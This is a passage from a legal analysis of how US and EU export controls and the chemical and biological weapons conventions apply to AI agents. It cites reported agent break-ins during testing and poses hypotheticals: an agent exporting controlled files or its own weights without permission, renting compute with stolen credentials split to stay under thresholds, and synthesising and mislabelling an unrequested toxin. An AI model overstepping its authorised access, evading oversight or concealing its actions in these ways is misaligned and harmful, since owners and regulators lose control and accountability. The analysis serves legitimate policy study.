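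BIS publishes a list of red flags, which are signs that a sale may not be what it seems, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. An exporter may normally take the customer's word unless there is a red flag, in which case it must ask questions. If the answers do not resolve the concern, it must hold off on the sale or contact BIS. It may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff not to ask about end use or by discouraging customers from mentioning it.

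Under the same guidance, a company can become liable through what one employee knows. If it has no procedure for passing such knowledge to senior staff, BIS may treat this as self-blinding too. This standard is stricter than any a prosecutor could rely on in the Hugging Face case, where the people at OpenAI who restarted the tests apparently had not heard what their colleagues had seen. Under export rules, OpenAI would have difficulty using that lack of communication as a defence.

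### Articles 4 and 5 of the EU regulation

The EU has two catch-all provisions in Regulation 2021/821. They require less of an exporter that has only its own suspicions to go on.

| | US, Part 744 | EU, Article 4 | EU, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Some or all items under US jurisdiction, depending on the rule | Unlisted dual-use items | Unlisted cyber-surveillance items |
| Main end uses | Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological; military and military-intelligence in certain countries | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and their missiles; military use in a country under an arms embargo | Internal repression; serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law |
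| Notice from the authority | Licence required | Licence required | Licence required |
| Exporter's own state of mind | "Knowledge", including awareness of a high probability | "Aware" | "Aware" from its due diligence findings |
| Effect of that state of mind | Licence required | Exporter must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence | As under Article 4 |

The regulation does not define "aware". In its 2024 guidelines on cyber-surveillance exports, the European Commission took it to mean positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and said that the mere possibility of misuse was not enough. It added that exporters had to take steps to find out. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter only has grounds for suspicion. An exporter who sees a 70 per cent chance of a forbidden use would thus probably "know" under American law, might not be "aware" under European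 law, and could still need a licence in a member state that has adopted the lower standard.

Article 5 is unusual because it covers harm that an exported item may do to people, not just its use in weapons. Even so, it applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance of people, and repression is an act of a government or its agents.

### Liability without fault

Wilfully violating American export law is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to a million dollars for each violation. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. BIS does not have to show wilfulness to bar a company from exporting or to impose civil penalties, which can reach twice the value of the transaction. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted that the government could impose civil sanctions under the export regulations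 without proving fault.

Under that ruling, liability without fault still requires a violation. A company that sends a listed item without the licence its destination requires has broken the rules even if a clerk misread the label. An unlisted item under a catch-all usually needs a licence only if the exporter knew of the end use, so a company that did not know has not violated the rule. Liability without fault therefore covers unintended harm only where the item is listed, BIS has given notice, or another rule applies regardless of knowledge.

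### The May 2025 statement on training AI models

AI chips tested the knowledge standard because Chinese companies that could not buy the best ones could still rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this on 13 May 2025 in a statement of about two pages. *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) says that training AI models on advanced chips "has the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), which include China, Russia and Iran.

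The existing catch-alls could therefore apply to a company that sold chips to a foreign cloud provider, if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for a customer headquartered in one of these places. They could also apply to a provider that already had the chips and began using them this way, and to an American who supported the training in any way.

The statement is ambiguous about what the exporter must know. Its opening condition is knowledge that the AI model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, but its examples mention only knowledge that the training will be for a customer from one of the restricted places. If the opening condition also applies to the examples, BIS was repeating existing law. If the examples are sufficient on their own, BIS was treating the customer's headquarters as a substitute for the purpose, based on its own finding about what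 such models might do. A potential use is not the same as a highly probable one, so a company that sold chips for training a Chinese weather model would have a good argument that it did not know of any weapons use.

The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) expected BIS to use the statement as groundwork for enforcement based on awareness of a high probability. BIS issued 11 new red flags on the same day as the statement. One is a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it ordered, which suggests the chips are going somewhere else. Another is a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

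BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models, even if they had broken no rule. BIS did not need to prove knowledge to list them.

### Section 744.24

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further in an interim final rule, which binds immediately while the agency collects comments. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the regulations.

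The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in the Federal Register, describes the new section as an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to companies that are based in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose parent company is based there. The threshold is more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips involved. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this is 95 servers with eight chips each, and adds that the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, since those chips never left the country.

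This rule uses the knowledge standard differently. The preamble describes the danger in terms of weapons, cyber-espionage, sabotage and disinformation, but the exporter needs to know only who gets the computing power and how much. A Chinese company that rented a thousand H100s to predict crop yields would be over the threshold, though BIS might grant the licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

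BIS also changed the test for knowledge. Under the older guidance, an exporter with no red flags could usually accept what it was told. In a note to section 744.24, BIS now expects the exporter to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the exporter is presumed to have "knowledge" unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that suppliers can no longer treat missing information as a sign that they need no licence.

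Here a seller can ask every question in good faith and still count as knowing because somebody else stayed silent, whereas wilful avoidance is the exporter's own conduct. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the definition of knowledge in section 772.1 has not changed. However, the exporter now bears much of the burden of showing that it did not know.

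The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre acquires its chips lawfully and later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even if the chips have not moved. Whoever has the chips must get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn recipients of this requirement in advance. The rule also extends to a customer's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a passage in the preamble that covers a data centre whose unrestricted client trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one.

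It is uncertain how much of this would survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recalls BIS's earlier advice that a company providing computing capacity was outside the regulations, because it sent the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that nobody has explained what happens to one that applies in time and gets no answer.

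### The control on model weights

The November rule also removed ECCN 4E091, the only entry on the American list aimed at AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security had created the entry in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, above a threshold of training compute. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it never did.

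Developers mostly saw 4E091 as a barrier to foreign data centres. But a listed item needs a licence regardless of intent, so if a model had copied its own weights to a server in a country for which a licence was required, the developer could have faced a civil penalty without knowing about the transfer. BIS never applied the entry to such a case, so this is an inference from how list-based controls work. Now that the entry is gone, closed weights are probably still covered by the regulations as unlisted items, but sending them abroad requires a licence only if another rule applies, such as a catch-all that depends on knowledge.

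### Whether an AI agent's behaviour can be an end use

Section 772.1 does not limit knowledge to human behaviour. It refers to a "circumstance" and its "future occurrence", which can be a tank leaking as well as a customer lying. On the wording alone, an exporter who is aware of a high probability that an AI agent will break into other people's computers could have knowledge of it.

The exporter's knowledge has to concern an end use on the prohibited list, and the listed end uses are human projects, such as designing missiles, stockpiling nerve gas and running intelligence agencies. The break-in at Hugging Face fits none of these categories, however likely it was.

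Some of the rules could arguably apply even when no human intends harm. The biological weapons catch-all covers items that will be used to design or produce a biological weapon, and it does not explicitly require the designer to be human. If an AI agent with access to laboratory equipment produced a dangerous pathogen that nobody had asked for, the government could argue that the agent had designed a biological weapon. But a pathogen normally becomes a weapon because someone means to use it as one, so the argument still depends on a human purpose, which is absent in this case.

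The closest existing rule is probably a condition attached to Licence Exception ACE, which lets companies export certain hacking tools without a licence. A company loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that the tool will interfere with a computer system without the owner's authorisation. That nearly describes what OpenAI's agents did. However, the exception covers specialised security products, and a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking is probably not one. The condition also refers to how the tool will be "used", so a company could argue that nobody used its model to attack anyone.

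Congress or BIS could add an end use defined by behaviour, such as operating a system that is likely to enter computers without permission. The knowledge standard would not need to change.

### An agent that sends a design abroad

Suppose an engineering firm in Ohio asks an AI agent to finish a stress simulation of a jet engine part by Friday. The design files contain listed technology, and sending them to Malaysia requires a licence. The firm's computers are too slow, so the agent opens an account with a Malaysian cloud provider, pays with a stored company card, uploads the files and runs the simulation there. Nobody at the firm wanted the files sent abroad, and nobody learns that they were until the bill arrives.

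Under settled law, transmitting controlled technology out of the United States by any method is an export, and BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving fault. The regulations define the exporter as the person with the authority to determine and control the sending, and the firm had that authority over its own files. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that the firm exported them and could face a civil penalty, although the familiar cases involve employees and misdirected shipments.

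The Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's assistant as a tool would help the government if a court extended it to export law. A company accused of intentionally accessing a computer can argue that it never meant its tool to access that computer. In a civil export case over listed technology, that argument is no defence, though it might reduce the penalty. A criminal case would fail unless someone at the firm had acted wilfully.

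European law may produce a different answer. For electronic transfers, the EU regulation defines the exporter as the person who "decides to transmit" the software or technology. It is not settled whether the firm made that decision when it gave an agent its files and an open internet connection. A court could find that it did, or that no person decided anything and the transfer therefore had no exporter.

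The agent's developer is further removed from the violation, because it never had the files and the firm chose what the agent could reach. American regulations forbid causing or permitting a violation, and the government might argue that the developer caused this one by selling a model that it knew would send files abroad. It is unsettled how far that provision extends to software suppliers.

If the files were unlisted, the case would depend on what the firm knew. Suppose the Malaysian provider works for a foreign missile programme, and the agent reads this on the provider's website, notes it in its written reasoning and uploads the files anyway. If an employee did the same, the employee's knowledge would probably be treated as the firm's. The law is unsettled on whether an agent's notes would count in the same way, as it is in computer-crime law. The firm's position would be worse if it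 had turned off the logs to avoid reading them, since that would look like people at the firm wilfully avoiding knowledge.

Renting the computing power is easier to analyse. The firm exported nothing by renting, and section 744.24 puts its duties on those who send or hold the chips. Those duties can apply only if the firm has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted place. If its parent were in Shanghai and the agent rented 800 H100s, the provider could need a licence, just as it could if a person had placed the order. In that respect the new section suits AI agents better than the older catch-alls do, because it depends on who receives the computing power and how much they receive.

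The requirement that providers ask who owns and controls their customers would work badly against an agent that acted entirely for itself. If the agent opened an account with stolen credentials, the provider's records would name the victim as the customer. The agent could also spread its rentals across unconnected data centres, keeping each rental below the threshold.

### Test results as awareness of a high probability

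Developers know more about how their systems misbehave than pump exporters know about their customers. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model uploads confidential files to foreign servers when local computers are slow, and the developer reads the report but sells the model unchanged. Under section 772.1, officials may infer awareness from conscious disregard of known facts, and selling the model despite the report would be a clear example of such disregard.

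Whether the developer "knew" would depend on whether the circumstance in question was a break-in during a particular run or a break-in at some point. In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 test runs led to break-ins, about one in 23,500, which is not a high probability for any one run. If the same rate held independently over 100,000 further runs, however, the chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^100,000, or roughly 98.6 per cent. This calculation is only an illustration, since the runs were hacking tests and ordinary customers set different tasks.

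American export rules generally depend on what the exporter knew at the time of a particular transaction. This favours the developer if the transaction is a single upload by a customer's agent, but it favours the government if the transaction is the sale of the model's weights to a foreign buyer who will run them millions of times, because the end use of an item plausibly includes everything the buyer's copy will do. No authority has adopted this second reading, and even under it the developer would know only that a break-in was probable, which is not yet a prohibited end use.

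Treating test results as knowledge could also discourage testing. The ban on self-blinding only partly addresses this, because it forbids a company from avoiding information that would normally reach it but does not clearly require it to run experiments. BIS could go further with a new rule, modeled on Section 744.24, that presumes a developer knows of a dangerous tendency whenever it cannot produce adequate test results. Small companies would find such a rule hard to meet.

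BIS could also avoid arguing about what the developer knew by sending the developer a notice. Once BIS informs a company that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk, the company needs a licence, whatever its own tests showed. A government laboratory that had measured the model's behaviour could supply the evidence. But BIS can send such a notice only for the end uses and end users named in its rules, and these do not include a break-in that an AI agent carries out without being asked.

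## Purpose in the biological and chemical weapons conventions

American export rules could cover a dangerous pathogen made by an AI agent only if it counted as a biological weapon, which seems to require a human purpose. The definitions of a weapon in the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention also depend on purpose, but neither requires proof that anyone meant to cause harm. Read literally, they may cover a poison that an AI system designed and an automated laboratory made, even if no person wanted it.

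### Article I and Article II(1)(a)

The biological convention opened for signature in 1972 and the chemical one in 1993. Their central definitions look alike but work differently.

| | Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article II(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | Microbes, other biological agents and toxins | Toxic chemicals and their precursors |
| Wording on purpose | "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" | "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" |
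| Types and quantities | Must have a peaceful justification | Must be consistent with the permitted purpose |
| Permitted purposes | Any peaceful purpose | Four kinds, set out in Article II(9) |
| Lists of substances | None | Three schedules, for inspections only |

States that join the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins whose type and quantity have no peaceful justification, so the ban does not cover peaceful stocks.

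According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government commentary, the Chemical Weapons Convention treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control.

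A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently, regardless of its origin or how it is made. The chlorine at a municipal waterworks is therefore a toxic chemical, and only its peaceful use keeps it from being a weapon.

### Why the drafters did not rely on a list

Chlorine purifies drinking water, and the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915. A treaty that banned chlorine by name would have closed waterworks, but omitting it would have permitted its use as a weapon. Biology poses the same problem, since doctors treat muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known.

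A list would also go out of date whenever a chemist made something new. The US commentary gives this as the reason for the broad wording, which is meant to cover unknown and future chemicals as well as familiar ones. Later events supported the drafters' choice. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered in November 2026, cites Russian operatives' use of a Novichok nerve agent on British soil in 2018. The parties did not add the Novichok family to the schedules until 2019, but the agent was already a chemical weapon under Article II. The statement adds that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was highly likely killed in 2024 with epibatidine, a frog toxin that was not on the schedules either.

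The schedules list the chemicals that governments must declare, and they guide inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. A small quantity of a newly designed poison that is not on the schedules could therefore be a prohibited weapon without prompting a routine inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

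### Type and quantity as evidence of purpose

Governments rarely admit to wanting a prohibited weapon, so both conventions refer to something that outsiders can observe. For example, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith rejected the suggestion by some American officials that riot-control agents, such as tear gas, fell outside the definition of a chemical weapon altogether. They tested the definition on a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with such an agent.

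They considered each permitted purpose in turn. Industry and medicine do not need howitzer shells. An army might want a few to train troops to operate among toxic chemicals, but not a stockpile. The only other military use they could think of was to use the chemical as a method of warfare, and police do not use howitzers for riot control. The shells were therefore chemical weapons, and the three could conclude this without knowing what any general intended.

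This resembles the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose for AI, since it infers purpose from outward facts. But the inference is sound only because somebody chose to fill those shells. An AI agent that confused grams with kilograms could order a thousand times too much of a chemical, and the delivery would look like stockpiling even though it resulted from a mistake. The owner would still fail the conventions' test, because the type and quantity must fit a peaceful purpose whatever the explanation.

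### What AI systems have designed so far

The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in *Science* on 6 August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functional viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and could help in developing treatments.

The same article reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory earlier in the year. Over six rounds of experiments, they tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

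An American drug-discovery company reported in 2022 that its software had generated about 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. The researchers had deliberately set it to look for toxic molecules, as a warning, and they made none of them.

People chose the goal in all three projects. A weapon-like substance with no human purpose behind it is still hypothetical, and one is less likely to appear unnoticed because laboratory work needs staff. But the projects show that design and testing are moving closer together. If an AI agent controls both, fewer people have a reason to look at what it is making.

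Chemists have also found weapons by accident. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader made tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for insecticides. His case would be easy to classify under the modern definition, because his first sample served agricultural research and tabun became a weapon when the army wanted it as one. An automated laboratory, unlike Schrader, might make something that nobody has a purpose for.

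### A toxin that nobody wanted

Suppose a company has repaired its automated laboratory and asks an AI agent to check over the weekend that the equipment works. Making any harmless compound would be enough. The agent decides that a harder product would test the machines more thoroughly, so it designs a new toxin and has the laboratory make half a kilogram, which the staff discover on Monday.

Toxins fall under both conventions. The case for calling this toxin a weapon under the chemical weapons convention is short. It is a toxic chemical regardless of who or what designed it, and all toxic chemicals are weapons except those intended for a permitted purpose. Nobody intended this toxin for anything, so the exception does not apply and the toxin is a chemical weapon by default. The company cannot argue that it had no hostile purpose, because the definition does not require one.

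The company could answer that it had an ordinary industrial purpose, which was to check its equipment. That reply is plausible, but the toxin's type and quantity must also fit the purpose. Half a kilogram of a deadly toxin is hard to justify for a test that a harmless compound would have served equally well. The toxin may therefore fall outside the exception even if a court attributes the company's purpose to it.

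The biological text depends even less on anyone's state of mind. A justification is a reason that someone could give for having the substance. Nobody can give a peaceful reason for having this much of it, and that is enough for the prohibition to apply. But a justification can appear later. If a scientist at the company wanted to keep a few milligrams to develop an antidote, only that sample would have a protective purpose.

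The parties to the biological convention have long read "toxin" to include synthetic versions of natural poisons. It is unclear whether the word also covers a poison with no natural counterpart, which an AI system might design. If it does not, the chemical convention would still cover that poison.

### Whether "intended" requires a person

Under the default argument, a chemical that nobody intended for anything does not meet the exception. One could also read "intended" to imply that somebody has the chemical and plans to do something with it. On that reading, the definition does not address a chemical that nobody has plans for.

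On the literal reading, if a cleaner mixes two products by mistake and fills a bathroom with poisonous gas, the gas is a chemical weapon, because it is a toxic chemical that nobody intended for any purpose. But international law requires a treaty's words to be given their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's object, and few governments would accept that a treaty to abolish chemical warfare covers accidents like this.

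The US Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond smeared irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door knob of a woman having an affair with her husband, and the victim burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the chemical convention, which copies its definition almost word for word. The majority overturned her conviction, observing that the government's reading would make a chemical weapons offender of a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar. It refused to apply the statute to a purely local crime without a clear instruction from Congress. Justice Scalia, who agreed only with the result, thought the definition plainly covered Bond's chemicals because she did not have them for a permitted purpose.

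Scalia's reasoning supports the default argument, but it did not prevail. But the majority's reasoning might not protect the company with the toxin, because it relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", and half a kilogram of deadly toxin is closer to that meaning than an irritant on a door knob.

The chemical convention also has a separate rule for by-products, in Article II(8). A factory does not become a weapons production facility merely because it makes a restricted chemical as an unavoidable by-product of permitted work, provided that the chemical does not exceed 3 per cent of the total product and the factory is open to declaration and inspection. Supporters of the default argument can point out that the drafters would hardly have needed this rule if an unwanted chemical could never cause legal trouble. Opponents can reply that the drafters dealt with unwanted chemicals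 through a narrow rule on factories, not through the word "intended". Either way, the weekend toxin would not qualify for the exemption, since it was avoidable and made up the whole product.

The default reading fits the words of Article II but goes further than most governments would probably accept. The case for it is strongest where type and quantity suggest a weapon, and weakest for the small accidental residues that any laboratory produces.

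### What a state owes for a private laboratory

Both conventions bind states, but a private company made the toxin. A company's conduct does not normally count as its government's, so the United States would not have broken its promise never to produce chemical weapons just because a laboratory in Ohio had made one.

Article IV of the biological convention also requires each party to prohibit and prevent the making and keeping of the substances it bans anywhere under the party's jurisdiction. Article VI of the chemical convention requires each party to take the measures needed to ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory are produced and kept only for permitted purposes. For this article, "production" means the formation of a chemical through chemical reaction. That can happen without anyone wanting the product, so Article VI is a safer basis for regulating automated laboratories than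 the default argument. Under it, a government can require companies to supervise their AI agents without first deciding that a forgotten container is a weapon. Security Council Resolution 1540 adds a parallel duty for all states.

If the toxin is a weapon, the state has heavier obligations. According to the US commentary, a party must destroy chemical weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, regardless of who owns them. It must also declare them to the OPCW. A government would therefore have a strong incentive to call the toxin hazardous waste rather than declare a chemical weapon on its territory.

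The emphasis on places matters for laboratories that accept orders over the internet. During the negotiations, governments could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical when a company the state partly owns develops it abroad. They therefore tied jurisdiction and control to the chemical's location. If the Ohio company's AI agent had used a laboratory in Singapore, the duty to destroy the toxin would fall on Singapore, even though the company is American.

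### Designing, making and keeping

While the toxin exists only as a file, it is neither a toxic chemical nor a biological agent. Both conventions forbid states to "develop" weapons, which could include design work in a weapons programme. But it would stretch the word to say that a state developed something when a private company's software produced a file nobody requested.

Control over a biological design usually begins when somebody orders the DNA needed to make it. Suppliers screen both the sequence and the customer. The Hindustan Times describes an October 2025 study in *Science* that found some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the screening software. The study tested this only on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies shipped fixes before publication. If an AI agent placed the order, suppliers would have to rely more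 on the sequence check, because the customer would be a genuine company with a good reputation.

Once the laboratory makes the toxin, the treaty definitions can apply to it, but the main American criminal offences still require a person to act knowingly. Section 175(a) of Title 18 of the US Code punishes anyone who "knowingly" produces a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, with up to life in prison. Use as a weapon includes production for anything other than a peaceful purpose. Section 229 makes it a crime to "knowingly" develop, produce or keep a chemical weapon. The company's staff knew that the laboratory was running, but not that it was making a toxin. A prosecutor could try to rely on the AI agent's written reasoning, but would face the same attribution problem as in a computer-crime case.

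British law is less explicit. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 forbids anyone to produce a toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, and it does not use the word "knowingly". But British courts presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly excluded that requirement, so the staff would probably have a defence.

The legal position changes on Monday, when somebody reads the label. Both conventions and the criminal statutes forbid keeping a prohibited substance as well as making one. Section 175(b) fits this case best. It sets a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity is not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose. The prosecutor does not have to prove any plan to use it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a machine gun case, the Supreme Court required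 proof that the defendant knew which features made the weapon illegal. A court would probably require similar proof here that the manager knew what the container held.

A manager who locked the container away in case it proved valuable would therefore take a serious risk. One who reported it at once and arranged its destruction should be safe, although the American sections set no grace period. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 is clearer. It gives a person charged with possession a defence if they had no reason to suspect that the object was a chemical weapon, or if they took all reasonable steps to inform the authorities as soon as they could after suspecting it.

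Criminal responsibility thus begins when someone discovers the toxin. If the toxin leaked on Sunday night, before anyone knew it existed, nobody at the company would have committed these offences. The same would be true if the AI agent had recorded the product under a false name and nobody had checked.

### Coverage and the "accountability vacuum"

Defenders of the existing definitions can cite the 2011 review conference, where the parties to the biological convention agreed that Article I covers all natural and artificial microbes and toxins, regardless of origin and method of production. The US commentary gives an equally broad interpretation of the chemical convention. On this view, AI is another method of production. If a general asks an AI system to design a virus for an attack, the virus is as clearly prohibited as one that the general's scientists bred by hand.

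Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, argue that technology has outpaced the definition of biological weapons and left an "accountability vacuum". Their competition paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, discusses microbes engineered to corrode pipelines or eat concrete, and attackers who hack a DNA synthesis company so that an order for a harmless protein yields a toxin. They propose extending the definition of a biological agent to cover harm to materials, and the definition of a weapon to cover computer code.

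The gap in the law is smaller than Borkar and colleagues suggest. Article I does not limit the kind of damage a microbe must do, but the 2011 statement refers only to humans, animals and plants, so a clarification about materials would be useful. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, likewise wants new measures to cover threats to materiel and agriculture as well as AI-enabled ones. The hacked synthesiser is a version of the hijacked agent, since a human attacker wanted its product. Article I would cover that product however it was made. Borkar and colleagues have a stronger point when they ask how anyone could enforce the rules against malicious code from an unknown sender on the other side of the world, but a new definition would not help find the culprit.

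Their amendments would make little difference to the weekend toxin. The new definition of a weapon would still cover computer code only if it were used for "hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and nobody at the company had a hostile purpose. The existing words "no justification" already cover the toxin better than the proposed addition would. There is a different legal gap before the toxin is discovered, because a prohibited substance can exist without anyone having committed an offence.

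Requiring human approval would narrow this gap. OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation by scientific advisers, concludes that human control must remain central and that keeping a "human in the loop" is essential. The advisers addressed only the science and left the politics to governments, so this is not an interpretation of Article II. But if national rules required someone to approve each substance before an automated laboratory made it, a court would always have a person whose purpose or carelessness it could examine. The benefit would depend on whether that person understood what they were approving, and a technician who clicked through 36,000 reaction mixtures would provide little scrutiny.

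### The treaty talks in December 2026

Officials have mostly discussed AI as a tool for people who want weapons. In its November statement to the OPCW, Britain described state and non-state actors prepared to break the rules, then warned that AI could change the nature and prevalence of the chemical threat. An American defence official, quoted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*, said that AI and automated chemistry were lowering the barriers to acquiring and using chemical weapons. The chemical convention's next review conference will be in 2028.

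The biological convention's 2022 review conference set up a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, the group has seven topics, including science and technology, compliance and verification, and national implementation. None is a new definition of a biological weapon. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block its report.

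At the session of 17 to 21 August, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, mentioned the recent AI-designed viruses in his opening remarks. He warned of a gap between fast-moving capabilities and governments' ability to understand them and prevent their misuse. The draft report would create a science and technology mechanism with a review group that reports to the parties every year. In *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson proposes that the mechanism take AI and the life sciences as its first theme, arguing that developers update AI models within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. The mechanism could also consider whether a substance that nobody wanted has a "justification". Its advice would carry some weight, although it could not amend Article I.

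Negotiators had agreed on about half of the draft by December 2025, as CBW Events reported at the time. By the end of the August session they had agreed on 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), including passages that delegates had accepted only informally. Even the formally agreed passages are provisional, because they do not bind any country unless the whole report is adopted.

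The remaining disputes have little to do with AI. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls as deeply contested. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports. Delegates also disagreed in August about whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding.

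UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, confirms that the Working Group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The parties then meet from 14 to 16 December and are due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

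Individual delegates, though not whole delegations, have begun to wonder whether another forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests that the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. The Protocol bans using biological weapons in war but not making or keeping them, so it would not prohibit an AI agent from making a toxin in a civilian laboratory.

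## The dual-use dilemma and the third-party wrongdoer

Treaties and criminal statutes mostly apply to whoever makes, keeps or uses a weapon. Ethicists have paid more attention to the scientist whose well-meant work makes the weapon possible. Many hold that she bears some responsibility for an attack, though less than the attacker does. But when an AI agent attacks without being asked to, there is no human attacker to bear the larger share of responsibility.

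### A scientist with good aims

Miller and Selgelid describe the dual-use dilemma as a choice between giving up a benefit and enabling someone else's wrongdoing. A scientist who abandons a vaccine study may leave people to die of the disease. If she goes ahead, a terrorist or a hostile government may use her results to kill. She intends only good, and the dilemma arises "because of the potential actions of others".

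One of their examples is a poliovirus that American scientists built from scratch with Defense Department money. The team followed a genome published on the internet, bought matching pieces of DNA from commercial suppliers and joined them. After three years they had a live virus that paralysed and killed mice. One of the scientists, Eckard Wimmer, said they had made it to warn that terrorists might not need a natural virus. The warning was convincing only because the method worked, so the same result created both the benefit and the danger.

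Miller and Selgelid divide the danger into three steps. The research has to produce something dangerous, a malevolent person has to turn it into a weapon and use it, and the attack has to harm the public. They would ask biologists about the first step, security experts about the second and public health experts about the third. Multiplying the probability of the harm by its size gives a crude measure of the danger, but they warn against trusting such estimates too much.

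They would often rather escape the dilemma than weigh its two sides. For example, a journal could publish a finding but give the details needed to repeat the experiment only to readers with security clearance. If no such solution exists, they think scientists should sometimes give up a project with great potential for misuse.

### Definitions with and without a wrongdoer

*A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (Forge, 2009) makes the label depend on circumstances, because almost anything has some conceivable bad use. An item is dual-use if there is a high enough risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that it can go into an improvised weapon. Weapons must not be the item's main purpose in either case. Forge holds that a threat requires a group that intends the bad use, so a threat can appear and disappear. He notes that scissors are dual-use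 from airport security until the passenger leaves the baggage claim.

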